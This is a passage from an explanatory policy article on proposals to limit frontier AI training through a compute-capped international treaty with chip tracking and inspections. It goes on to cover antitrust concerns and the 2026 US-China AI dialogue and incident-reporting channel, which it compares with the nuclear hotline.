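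The main limit is on the number of computing operations used to train a model.

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition has to approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The prohibition is strict. DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum of training computation. California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26 operations, a hundred times that maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

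Compliance checks would rely on tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones and very few manufacturers make them. The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to those data centres to check that the chips were running permitted models rather than training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this checking.

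Small groups of chips matter less because they take much longer to do the same amount of computation. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, while 10,000 would need about three days.

The treaty would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Without such a ban, better methods would gradually make the limit on training less effective. If they made training three times as efficient every year, after two years a permitted run could produce a model that now takes nine times the permitted computing power.

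Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology, hurting the industry and financial markets, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist, and propose reaching it in stages.

### Cheating and hidden progress

Hiding chips is the most obvious way to cheat. Just 1% of the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, if kept hidden in one place, could complete a prohibited training run in less than five days.

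One run would not produce a superintelligence, though. A secret project would need many experiments, a lot of electricity and staff who kept quiet for years. If inspectors and spies had a 10% chance of discovering it each month, they would have a 72% chance of discovering it within a year and a 92% chance within two. Imperfect checks could therefore be enough, provided they exposed the project before it succeeded.

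Secret research is harder to catch than secret training, because a few people can develop a better method with little equipment. Governments would have to rely mostly on informants, and a researcher in China who reported a state project to foreign inspectors would take an enormous risk. The United States, for its part, would have to ask private companies to open their most valuable work to a rival. Devices that reveal only whether a chip is training a model or running one could reduce how much the companies have to expose, if engineers can build ones that both sides trust.

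### Countries outside the deal

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, it would take perhaps two years for anyone else to catch up. They want the coalition to attract other countries by offering security guarantees and access to computing power, and to impose economic sanctions on any that refuse to join.

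Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI and signed the employees' letter, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. All other countries together have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers, which supports his view. But a two-year pause is useful only if researchers make a lot of progress on safety in that time, and a pause of decades would need nearly everyone to take part.

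### Antitrust law and entrenched companies

American companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break the law. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to restrict output together, even for good reasons. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

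Similar public statements are not by themselves a secret deal, and American law largely protects people who jointly petition the government, as the employees did. A government-imposed limit would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying a rule rather than an agreement with its competitors. But the lawsuit could still discourage the detailed conversations about pace and safety that companies would need before such a rule existed. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

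The same law exists partly to stop leading companies from protecting themselves against newcomers, and a pause could give them that protection. Under MIRI's treaty, a company that had already trained a very large model could go on selling it, but a start-up could not train a competitor. The leaders would also lose their next generation of models, which they have borrowed and spent heavily to build. A government could reduce the leaders' advantage by taxing the profits on existing models or requiring their owners to license them to others.

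The problem is similar between countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, while China might complain that it preserved the better American models. Both objections could be right, since the United States would keep its current models but could no longer use them to extend its lead.

### Enforcement as a cause of conflict

A treaty needs a response to violations, and the response could start the war the treaty was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition could "sufficiently suppress" AI development elsewhere. Sanctions might be enough against a small country, but they would probably not stop a nuclear power that believed superintelligence would make it safe. The remaining options would be sabotage or an attack.

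Without a treaty, however, governments might still attack each other's AI projects, and they would have worse information. In the earlier example of 200 AI projects, inspections that cut the error rate for harmless projects from 10% to 1% would reduce false alarms from 19 to about two. A treaty can also set out slower steps, such as a demand for an explanation, an inspection and a deadline for shutting down the chips. The danger would be greatest when a state expelled inspectors, because its rivals would then have a strong reason to assume the worst.

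### The September agreement

The United States and China have agreed to much less than any of this. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

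*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", promised the next exchange "in November 2026" and referred to "AI incidents". Neither passage defines an incident or mentions a limit on development. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

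Similar talks have lapsed before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Attaching the new dialogue to trade talks may protect it, because both governments have strong reasons to keep those talks going, but it could also lead them to bargain over AI safety along with tariffs.

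### What happened in November

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the next exchange, in Shenzhen, to cover testing methods as well as the alert channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI and that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

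The leaders met, but it is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the dialogue that they had promised. In his account of the trip, Bessent does not mention shared tests, a working alert line or who would answer it.

The military agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is vague. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second phrase could leave small attacks to machines. He did not describe any way to check compliance. A day later, a conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, partly because the United States opposed one.

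Competition continued in the same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that this did not affect the military agreement. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip controls would test the fragile détente.

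### Compared with the nuclear hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It was meant to let leaders explain themselves before a misunderstanding became a war. It did not limit weapons, and both countries went on to build thousands more. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other at once of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel resembles this promise more than it resembles the hotline.

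Nuclear accidents are easier to report than AI accidents because governments own all nuclear weapons and usually know where they are, while private companies run most frontier models. In July, Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials could have denied involvement in good faith, and Beijing might later have taken the denial for a lie. A channel between the two governments would therefore be useful only if American and Chinese companies had to report accidents to their own governments quickly.

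A warning can also be false. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could call it an accident, so officials would need to send technical evidence that the other side could check. That evidence might reveal how the model worked, or a flaw that the other side could exploit.

A channel is useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages and small incident reports could build that habit and would show each side whom to call.

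### Which links could break

The channel and an agreed slowdown would act on different parts of the chain from rivalry to accidents, crises and weaker cooperation.

| Link | Incident channel | Verified slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry leads to haste | Leaves it | Weakens it if both sides trust the checks |
| Haste leads to unsafe AI | Leaves it, though shared testing methods could help | Gives developers more time for safety |
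| Unsafe AI causes harm abroad | Can limit the harm if the warning is early | Makes the most dangerous new models less likely |
| Harm abroad causes a crisis | Can break it by explaining an accident | Has little direct effect |
| A crisis creates distrust | Can weaken it if the reports prove honest | Could worsen it if one side suspects cheating |
| Conflicting laws delay a response | Can bypass them, but only between two governments | Leaves it unless the treaty covers reporting |
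| Fear of a rival's rise leads to an attack | Leaves it | Can weaken it by slowing the shift in power |

The channel is most useful after something has gone wrong. It would not have given OpenAI's engineers another month to test their model before July's break-in. Nor would it have helped the European officials who lost access to American models in June, because they have no part in it.

A slowdown would act earlier in the chain, but it would need inspections that neither government has accepted. Without them, the United States and China could still do some of the preparation by registering their large data centres, comparing methods for testing models and requiring companies to report serious incidents within hours. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could name the office that answers the alert line in each capital and agree on what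 counts as an incident. Neither country would have to give up any of its position in the AI race to do this.
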